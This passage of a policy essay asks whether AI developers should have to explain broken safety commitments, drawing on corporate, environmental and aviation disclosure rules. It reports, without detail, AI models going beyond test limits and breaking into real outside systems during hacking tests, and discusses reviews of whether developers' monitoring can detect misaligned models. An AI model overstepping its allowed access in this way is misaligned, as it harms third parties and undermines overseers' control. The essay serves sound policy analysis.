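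A company must describe the nature of the waiver and name the officer who received it (Mondaq, *Disclosure of codes of ethics for senior officers*). This duty also covers implicit waivers, in which the company learns of a serious departure from its code and fails to act. The company does not have to give its reasons or a plan. It can post the notice on its own website if it has announced in advance that it will do so (eCFR).

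This rule has revealed almost nothing, even though it is demanding, with a definite event, a named person and a short deadline. *Placebo Ethics* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, 2010) found one waiver under section 406 in five years in a random sample of 200 listed companies.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller checked whether executives at the other 199 companies had done anything that needed a waiver. They compared the disclosed waivers with the transactions with insiders that a separate rule makes companies list at the end of the year. An earlier draft of their paper, which Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of ethics waivers under SOX* (2010) quotes, counted 30 apparent problem cases over four years but only one disclosed waiver.

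The count of waivers may be slightly low. Compliance Week's *Ethics waivers rare, most posted on corporate web sites* reports that companies usually post their few waivers on their websites instead of filing them with the SEC, and website notices are easier to miss. Even so, waivers seem far rarer than the conduct they should cover.

Donald Langevoort's reply, *Placebo Statutes?*, sets out Rodrigues and Stegemoller's two explanations: companies, presumably on their lawyers' advice, failed to follow the letter or spirit of the rule, and the SEC explained the rule badly. The two problems reinforce each other, since a vague definition of a waiver gives lawyers room to argue that none has occurred. A company can also write its code to allow conflicts of interest that the board approves. Board approval then complies with the code, so there is no waiver to disclose.

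Few waivers are published, so there is little evidence on how investors respond to them. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, notes that earlier studies had fewer than 50 observations and analyses all the filings from 2004 to 2020.

The codes themselves may still do some good. ScienceBlog's *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* describes research finding that companies whose senior financial officers had adopted a code corrected their published earnings less often. That may be because careful companies are more likely to adopt a code, and the finding does not show that disclosing waivers helps.

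### American disclosure of weak financial controls

Companies take another duty in the same Act much more seriously. Under section 404, managers must assess each year whether the company's controls over its financial reporting work. These controls are routine checks, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a major error in the accounts will go undetected. If managers find one, they must disclose it and can't describe the controls as effective.

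At larger listed companies, an independent auditor also examines the controls and publishes an opinion, but smaller companies are exempt. SEC guidance from 2007 encourages companies to describe how they plan to repair their controls, and many do, although the rules don't strictly require a plan. Companies must report material changes to their controls every quarter, so investors can often follow the repair.

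#### Share prices and executives

Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Information Uncertainty*, found that when 330 companies disclosed internal-control weaknesses under section 302 of the Act, which covers executives' unaudited certifications, their shares fell by an average of 1.8% relative to the market. The return that investors demanded for holding the shares rose by about 0.7 percentage points. Disclosures by 383 companies in audited reports under section 404 had no noticeable effect on either measure.

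Investors reacted only to the unaudited reports, perhaps because the audited ones came from larger companies, which investors already knew more about. They probably also knew about some of the weaknesses by the time the audited reports came out. Hammersley, Myers and Shakespeare (2008), who also studied disclosures under section 302, found that the price reaction depended partly on how severe a weakness was and how vaguely it was described.

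Johnstone, Li and Rupley (2011) found that companies that disclosed material weaknesses later had higher turnover among directors, audit committee members and top executives. Companies where the quality of these groups improved were also more likely to fix the weaknesses. These are correlations, and some of the executives might have left anyway because the business was in trouble.

#### Repairs and hidden weaknesses

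According to the data company Audit Analytics, auditors judged controls ineffective at roughly one in six of the companies they examined for 2004, the first year of these audits. By 2010 the share had fallen below one in twenty. Many companies evidently repaired their controls, and investors seem to have valued the auditor's confirmation. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) found that after auditors confirmed a change in the quality of a company's controls, such as a repair, the return that shareholders required changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

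Part of the decline may come from companies and auditors reporting fewer of the weaknesses that exist. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of poor controls. These companies had a weakness when they published the wrong figures, so they should have disclosed it, but only a minority did, and the proportion fell over time.

The incentives help explain this. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) compared companies that had disclosed their weaknesses before correcting their accounts with companies that had not. They found no evidence that the companies that hadn't disclosed suffered more, and lawsuits and changes of management and auditor were more likely at those that had. An earlier disclosure gives a plaintiff's lawyer a document to quote and makes it harder for executives to say they did not know.

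The duty is also expensive. Rose cites a case study by Sneller and Langendijk of one company's first year under section 404. Its staff spent 12 times as many hours on the assessment as the SEC had predicted, and its audit fee rose by 50%.

### Which features go with a response

| Duty | Trigger | Outside check | Reader with power | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK governance code | Departure from a shared provision | Little checking of the reasons | Shareholders, who seldom use it | More compliance, but little sign that reasons matter |
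| Shanghai dividend rule | Payout below 30% of profit | Stock exchange | The exchange, with some help from small investors | Higher payouts and fewer dealings with insiders |
| US ethics waivers | Waiver of the company's own code | None in routine use | SEC, in principle | One waiver at 200 companies in five years |
| US control weaknesses | Serious flaw in financial controls | Auditor, at larger companies | Investors, boards and the SEC | Some price falls, more turnover, many repairs, some concealment |

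These four duties differ in many ways, including country and subject, so the table can't show which feature matters most. It suggests that defining a failure specifically is useful mainly when outsiders can see the failure. Anyone can calculate a dividend ratio from the accounts. A waiver is just as specific, but it may be recorded only in board minutes, or may consist of the board deciding to do nothing.

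Outside audits appear to do more to encourage honest reporting than to strengthen the market's reaction to it. American investors did not respond more strongly to weaknesses in audited reports. But managers who know that an auditor will test the controls have more reason to look for problems, and a company can't end the matter just by announcing that it has fixed them. Rice and Weber show that auditors also miss weaknesses or agree to leave them out.

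Power over companies matters less when nobody has the job of using it. British shareholders can vote directors out, a more drastic step than sending a supervisory letter, but each shareholder has little to gain from reading a governance report. The Shanghai exchange had weaker powers but employed people to follow up on every company that chose to explain.

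## Do the conditions that gave these duties force hold for AI developers?

Most of these conditions do not hold for AI developers. An independent statistician measures the inflation that the Bank of England has to explain, and a regulator writes the code that British companies follow. A frontier developer writes its own safety commitments and is often the only one who can see whether it has kept them. Audits, whistleblowers and outside reviewers can provide some of the missing outside scrutiny. Even with excellent reviewers, a severe AI accident might be irreversible, and a developer that keeps a burdensome promise might fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

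| Condition | Open letters on inflation | UK governance code | AI safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the breach | Anyone who reads the official statistics | Anyone, for some provisions; only the board, for others | Often only the developer |
| Who fixes the commitment | The government | The FRC | The developer |
| Who answers | The Chancellor, mildly; MPs, more freely | Shareholders, who seldom use their power | Several officials with uneven powers, plus users and investors |
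| Whether the failure can be repaired | Usually, at a cost | Usually | Often, but perhaps not after a severe accident |
| Whether a rival gains when the promise is kept | No | Seldom | Often |

### Who sees the breach

The official inflation figure is public, so the Bank never has to decide whether to disclose a missed target. Outsiders can spot a missing AI safety report about as easily, but they usually can't spot a skipped test or a faulty filter, and sometimes the developer doesn't know about it either.

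On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search left out some tests in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across those tests in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incidents were not necessarily breaches of a commitment, but a developer can miss a breach in the same way. Anthropic was searching its own records for such cases and still did not find one of them until about seven months after it happened.

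In August Anthropic also published a Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, mentions that a classifier (an automated filter for dangerous material) had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. A 30-day deadline for explaining the gap, counted from its start, could have passed long before anyone knew about it.

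Outsiders catch some failures. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in nine of 43 runs of its hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond what the test allowed, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own account in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute knew what had happened because it ran the tests, but testing a model reveals little about whether the developer followed its own procedures.

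Employees can see those procedures, and SB 53 protects some of those who report to the Attorney General or, according to the California Legislature's analysis, to a federal authority. Such reports are probably the best existing way to learn of a breach that managers want to hide, but they are haphazard because someone has to know about the breach, recognise it as one and be willing to risk their job, whatever the law says about retaliation.

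Audits are more regular. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning what the work involves. Auditors will miss some problems, as they do when they audit American companies' financial controls, but a company that expects an audit has a reason to look for its own breaches first.

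### Trust but verify

There is a respectable argument for letting developers write their own commitments, as long as someone checks them. *Trust but verify* was the motto of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

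They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to resolve this dilemma by producing more evidence. Developers have much of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims about the risks and how well the practices work.

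Singer and colleagues write that California still needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. That detail matters a great deal for judging compliance, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a named test before a release but can do very little with a promise of appropriate testing.

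So far California has relied more on trusting developers than on checking whether they comply. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, concludes that the law offers only "disclosure of intent". Events since then support these criticisms. The Midas Project raised both disputes over OpenAI's framework based on public documents, and no official has publicly settled either.

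Regulators also have to compete with developers to hire the few people who know enough to judge a developer's compliance. One of the Carnegie report's writers, for example, has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Who fixes the commitment

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, whereas the Bank of England can't raise its inflation target to 4% in a bad year, because the government sets the target. ARI points out that SB 53 would even let a developer declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

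Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, in February. Anthropic had updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, while it was measuring how close its models had come to them. It was open about this, and the new thresholds may well be better. But a reader of the governor's letters never has to work out whether the Bank has moved the target since the last letter.

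A developer can choose which of its promises the law will enforce. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on how it uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin and defended both this framework and the decision to give up the promise to pause as necessary for flexibility.

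The argument for flexibility is fair, because a good test in this field can be useless a year later. A government that set the thresholds by statute would probably get some wrong and be slow to correct them. But that doesn't mean each developer must make the final decision on its own standard.

The EU's code of practice, which independent experts wrote, is a partial alternative. The European Commission expects a developer that doesn't adhere to the code to explain how its own measures satisfy the AI Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. This is much like comply or explain. Such a developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. However, it explains itself to the AI Office and not to the public, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Signatories also write their own frameworks, so the shared standard covers how a company should manage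 risk more than how much risk it may take.

### Who answers

The Chancellor replies to every open letter from the Governor of the Bank of England, though blandly, and shareholders can vote out a company's board. People who use an AI model can stop using it, but nobody has to answer their questions.

Investors in a private developer are better placed to ask questions, but they may not want what the public wants. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company, while investors bear much of the cost of delaying a model for a promised test. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing by late October. A listing would bring in more shareholders with the power to ask questions, but most would have the same financial interest as the current investors.

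Public officials have better reasons to ask for explanations, but their powers vary. California's Attorney General can sue but may have to keep an investigation confidential, and the state's emergency office receives reports of incidents rather than breaches of safety commitments. The EU's AI Office is most like the Shanghai stock exchange because it can ask a developer follow-up questions, but the public may never see the answers.

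Someone who can't punish a developer can still be useful if they know enough to find the weak points in the developer's explanation and are free to publish them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best example so far.

#### METR disagrees in public

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR on 20 October 2026, assesses the part of the August Risk Report where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"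 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their criticism was blunter than anything a Chancellor has recently written to a governor.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had, however, withheld some examples from the public version of its own report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned that the missing evidence was unfavourable, but not what it was. This is better than a redaction where nobody outside the company has seen the missing material.

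METR had found fault with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that the risk from AI automating research was very low. The case rested partly on a survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had since appeared, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It expected Anthropic to update the public version. A reader without the survey data could not have found the miscount.

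By then an outside reader could also check what Anthropic was leaving out. METR saw an unredacted report on sabotage risk in March, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the redactions and the argument.

#### More access, less to publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

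METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Inflation figures don't lead to this kind of dispute. If crossing a threshold obliges a developer to act, somebody has to decide whether it has been crossed, but METR could only offer an opinion.

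Anthropic's public wording had also been more confident than its private wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the public version Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" doubled the company's research speed. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

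The greater access came with heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. They could share their main conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. An evaluator that sees more of a company's secrets will probably always have more that it can't publish. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which makes the evaluator's independence very important.

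Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to be one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law rather than from the bank.

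The objection about authority is the stronger one. METR's published criticism suggests that its social ties have not made it timid, at least so far. But Anthropic invited METR in, and a developer with more to hide could decline to invite anyone, or end the arrangement after a bad review.

### Whether the failure can be repaired

An explanation and a remediation plan make sense when there is still something to remedy. The Bank of England could correct its policy while inflation was high after 2021, and inflation eventually came back down, though people were poorer for it and some of the losses were permanent. Shareholders can replace the directors of a weak board, even though such a board can do great damage to a company. After an AI-assisted biological attack, an explanation and a remediation plan would be useful mainly to investigators.

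Anthropic recognises the distinction in its *Risk Report*, which deals separately with reversible and irreversible threats from its models. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Quarterly letters would suit such a change much less well than they suit inflation, which usually has some warning signs.

The best reply is that a developer can break a safety commitment long before anyone is hurt, because most of these commitments are precautions, such as testing a model or guarding its weights. The governor, by contrast, writes after inflation has missed its target, when the harm has already begun. In this respect a duty to explain might be more useful for AI than for inflation, because there might still be time to run a missed test or withdraw the model.

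This reply is persuasive for breaches that come to light early, but less so when a filter has a gap for eleven months or an audit reports a year after a release. Explaining a breach also improves safety only if somebody acts on the explanation. ARI notes that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has identified in a model already in use, and argues that a federal law should include emergency powers. Officials could learn from an explanation that they need to use such powers, but a duty to explain couldn't replace them.

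### Rivals who gain from a kept promise

The Bank of England can raise interest rates to meet its target without losing its role to a competitor, but an AI developer that holds back a model to finish its safety tests may lose customers and researchers to one that didn't wait. The developer may also believe that falling behind would be bad for safety. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards across the industry by example. He says this is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

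He may be right, but a developer could use this argument to explain almost any breach, and Anthropic used a similar one when it gave up its promise to pause. Outsiders could seldom disprove it, so it could easily become boilerplate in developers' explanations. A demanding recipient would at least ask which rival the company had in mind and how long the promised test would have taken.

Competition also limits what a developer will explain. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more. The Bank of England must release market-sensitive news carefully, but it has no competitor that could use its forecasts to overtake it.

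Promises still have some value when companies compete. Listed companies have rivals too, although appointing an independent chair rarely loses them customers. Amodei's examples of costly decisions include strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to Mythos. Even Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that such choices came at substantial cost. A company may also win business by being reliable.

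A legal duty to explain breaches would make candour less of a disadvantage. It would do much less about the burden of keeping a promise, because developers would still have made different promises. Only a common minimum standard would spread that burden, and only among the developers it covered. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, makes a similar argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, where he calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight to back up the companies' voluntary commitments.

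## Would the duty make developers promise less?

The duty could make developers promise less. Because it applies only to broken promises, developers that make none would be exempt, and those that make precise ones would be the most exposed. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has promised that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release, while a rival has promised such tests "where appropriate". If both release an untested model, only Larkfield has to explain itself, and its lawyers may well advise it to adopt the rival's vaguer wording.

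Developers' behaviour so far gives this objection some support, though they wrote many vague promises before any law made them binding. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to promise something specific, and by reducing the risk that explaining a breach will hurt the developer in court. American environmental law has used the second approach since the 1990s, with mixed results.

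### Shaming the companies that promise most

Some people who track AI developers' commitments share this worry. They have objected to suggestions of a public wall of shame for companies that back away from safety promises, arguing that it would discourage promises specific enough to be broken. They also think a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any, but a list of broken promises would make the first company look worse.

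One suggested remedy is a scorecard that covers the same safety measures for every company and marks each as not promised, promised or done. A promise would then always look better than silence. The trackers reply that current promises are too vague and varied to compare this way, and that outsiders should pay more attention to what companies do. If they are right about the vagueness, there is less precision to lose, but a duty to explain breaches would still put the few precise promises at risk.

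AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors developers' safety practices, wants companies to announce both their plans and their commitments, and to make clear which is which. It also recommends conditional promises. A developer might promise a safeguard if a particular warning sign appears, or a burdensome measure if it gets assurance that all its main rivals will take it too. Such promises can be precise, but they become nearly impossible to break if the developer alone decides whether the condition has been met.

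### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the burden of explaining breaches could lead a developer to make vague promises. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate the incentive but don't measure its size.

Suppose a developer can make a strict promise or a vague one. The strict promise brings it a benefit of 10, because customers and regulators trust it more, but the developer misses it with probability 0.4. The vague promise brings a benefit of 6, but the developer misses it with probability 0.05, since almost anything counts as keeping it. Each miss reduces the developer's benefit by *c*, which covers the work of explaining, the bad publicity and the legal risk.

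On average, the strict promise is worth 10 − 0.4*c* to the developer and the vague one 6 − 0.05*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 4 ÷ 0.35, or about 11.4. If the developer loses more than that by explaining a miss, it does better with the vague promise.

Now suppose the law sets a minimum level of detail, such as requiring every promise to name a test and a date. The vague promise becomes easier to break, and its miss rate rises to 0.25. It is now worth 6 − 0.25*c*, so the developer chooses it only when *c* exceeds 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 26.7.

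| Cost of explaining a miss | Strict promise | Vague promise, no legal minimum | Vague promise, with legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 30 | −2.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

At a cost of 15, the legal minimum makes the strict promise the better choice. At 30, or any other cost above 25, both promises have negative value once the minimum applies, so a developer would prefer to promise nothing. The minimum therefore needs to come with a requirement to make some promises. California already requires a framework from about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, but they can still promise very little in it.

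The model leaves out the main purpose of the duty, which is to make developers try harder. If the developer halved its miss rate on the strict promise to 0.2, the switching point would rise to 26.7 even without a legal minimum, although the extra effort would cost something. A promise backed by a duty to explain might also be more credible, and therefore worth more than 10.

The model also assumes that every miss becomes public. A developer that expected to hide half its misses would still choose the strict promise until *c* reached about 22.9, but the public would hear about only half of the misses. A real developer could also revise a promise shortly before it fell due. The model includes only benefits to the developer, and the public might lose far more than 4 when a strict promise becomes a vague one.

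### Have binding rules made promises weaker?

No developer has yet faced a full duty to explain breaches, so the evidence is indirect. Much of the loose wording in developers' commitments is older than the laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), in a passage readers quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggested "escape clauses" that would release a developer from its promises if a rival without similar commitments was close to building more capable models.

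Anthropic's escape clause widened, according to GovAI. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" in their promises to pause. Google DeepMind had said that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through red-teaming. In 2025 it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". California's duty to comply was not yet in force, so it can't have directly caused the change, though the company may have expected legislation.

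Two findings from the same study fit the objection better. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers, possibly because these companies face less pressure to carry out their promises and so can more easily publish ambitious ones. Promises about protecting models from theft were also more precise than promises about preventing misuse. A combination of the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 74% for security but only 40% for safeguards on released models. Security teams can use established methods from other industries, so they have a better idea of what they can deliver. This roughly fits the model, in which a developer risks little by being precise where it expects to succeed. Another possible explanation is that nobody yet knows how to write a precise promise about misuse.

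#### Separate documents and softer goals

The strongest evidence for the objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance. A company that put its most ambitious promises in the legal document would risk penalties for no obvious gain. Still, the legal documents are not weaker in every respect. OpenAI's, for example, covers loss of control, which its older framework does not.

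Anthropic's decision in 2026 to replace its promise to pause with non-binding goals also fits the objection, although the company blamed competition, not the law. According to GovAI, the old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Strict promises can thus distort the tests meant to trigger them. GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments that the company would not follow in practice.

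One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the promise at any time, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Calling the policy a statement of intentions would have been more honest, but it would also have helped Anthropic avoid a duty to explain, since a company can't breach a statement of intentions.

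Yet Anthropic also added promises in the same revision. It committed to keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, and to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and comparable in cost. Its board must approve a Risk Report when the decision to proceed rests partly on how much the company adds to existing risk. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that newer frameworks were more complete than older ones. Anthropic's new promises, at least, are mostly about procedures and existing safeguards, which a company can control much better than whether a model it hasn't built will be safe enough.

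Developers also weaken their commitments for reasons unrelated to a duty to explain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mentions companies that once broadly prohibited military work and have since changed course. Rules about military customers have little to do with the catastrophic-risk frameworks that state laws cover. So if promises weakened after lawmakers introduced a duty to explain, it would be hard to tell how much the duty contributed.

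### When an explanation becomes evidence

A more immediate reason for developers to dislike explaining a breach is that California's Attorney General, or someone else, may quote the explanation in court. *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports a warning that consumers could also cite companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. A developer might reasonably hesitate to be the first to call its own conduct a breach.

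The direct penalties are modest for companies of this size. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* contrasts SB 53 with an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, that would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models. Lawyers may therefore worry more about how an explanation would look in a lawsuit under another law.

Even before a company has anything to explain, this fear can give it a reason not to look for problems. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of a firm that suspects a fault in its factory's smokestack scrubber, which removes pollutants. Repairs might be cheap, but the firm may prefer not to check if finding the fault makes the regulator more likely to learn of it. An AI developer could similarly decide not to search its old test records.

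Something like this happened to the brewer Coors. It paid for an expensive audit of its plant in Golden, Colorado, which found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed, although regulators would never have known of the violations without the audit.

### What American polluters reported

Cases like this led to calls for legal protection, and many states responded with three main kinds. Some states made audit information "privileged", which generally kept regulators and courts from using it beyond the violation the company had reported. Some reduced penalties for companies that met strict conditions, and others waived penalties completely. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) estimated how each kind of protection affected toxic emissions, using data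 on 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003.

| Protection | Estimated effect on toxic emissions |
|---|---|
| Privilege for audit information | 8% to 16% lower |
| Reduced penalties | Lower, but not always statistically significant |
| Complete immunity from penalties | 5% to 12% higher |

Both privilege and immunity encourage companies to look for violations and fix them. But immunity also removes much of the reason to avoid violations, and this effect seems to have been stronger. For AI, the comparison suggests protecting a developer's statement while still allowing a penalty for the breach.

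The estimates warrant some caution because the facilities reported their own emissions, and because 20 of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege, which left few states with only one of the protections. In states with both, the estimated effects would largely cancel out. A later version of the study, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again found that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

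#### Good companies improve and report small things

Since 1995, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it (usually within 60 days) and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

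*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with similar ones that had not. After reporting, facilities had 20% fewer accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group, and inspectors visited them 17% less often. Relative to similar facilities that had not reported, releases fell only at facilities with clean records, not at those with recent violations.

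This is evidence that reporting can accompany real improvement, but these facilities volunteered. Some may have been improving anyway, perhaps under new managers. The duty would also cover developers with poor records, and the study gives little reason to think explaining a breach would make them safer.

The kinds of violations companies reported are more worrying. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of the violations in the EPA's self-reporting cases concerned reports and record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Of the 600 self-reported violations described in an EPA newsletter, 511 were failures by the phone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries at its sites. The fines proposed for self-reported violations, before any reduction, also suggested that the violations were relatively minor. An AI developer with similar incentives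 might explain a late system card but say nothing about a skipped safety test.

The evidence conflicts on whether more inspections encourage companies to report serious violations. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that reported violations with 551 that were caught, and found no evidence that inspections increased self-reporting. But Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were more likely to report after closer scrutiny.

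### Leniency for airlines

In return for leniency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires more than a remediation plan that a company writes alone. Since 1990 it has run a programme that reduces enforcement action against airlines that report systemic problems and work with their local FAA office on a "comprehensive fix", according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Under a separate programme for airline employees, described in the FAA's *AC 120-66C*, the agency promises to take no action over apparent violations unless they fall under specific exclusions.

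It is less clear how well such leniency works. *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found limited progress in the FAA's early efforts to get airlines to check themselves and report violations. Decades later, another GAO report of the same title recommended that the FAA evaluate whether a broader programme of lighter enforcement was meeting its goals, and the FAA agreed.

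In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for the accident to be accepted into the employee programme, which protects employees from legal and disciplinary reprisals. The accident was accepted, an FAA inspector complained, and the Office of Inspector General carried out an audit. A similar protection for AI developers would need to exclude breaches that contribute to serious harm, as the EPA's policy does.

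### Polluters cannot rewrite the rules

An important limitation of these precedents is that an AI developer can avoid violations by loosening its own safety framework. A factory can decide whether to look for violations and report them, but it can't loosen its own emissions limit. Legal protection would help by lowering the cost of an honest explanation. In the illustrative model, reducing that cost from 15 to 10 would be enough to keep the developer from making its commitments vague, though it would still have some incentive to promise less.

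Audit privilege is also an imperfect model, because it worked partly by keeping information from regulators, while a duty to explain requires publication. A law could make an explanation public but bar anyone from using it in court to prove the breach, though officials could still prove it with other evidence. Developers might find this less reassuring than secrecy, since regulators and plaintiffs could use the published explanation to find that evidence.

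Minimum content set by law addresses the incentive more directly, but the existing rules in California and the EU still let a developer choose an easy target. Larkfield could make a detailed promise to run a test that every AI model passes. If it expected to miss that promise only 5% of the time, the switching point in the model would return to 11.4. The legal minimum would at least let customers and legislators see how easy the test was and compare it with what Larkfield's rivals had promised.

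## How could the duty be written so that it works?

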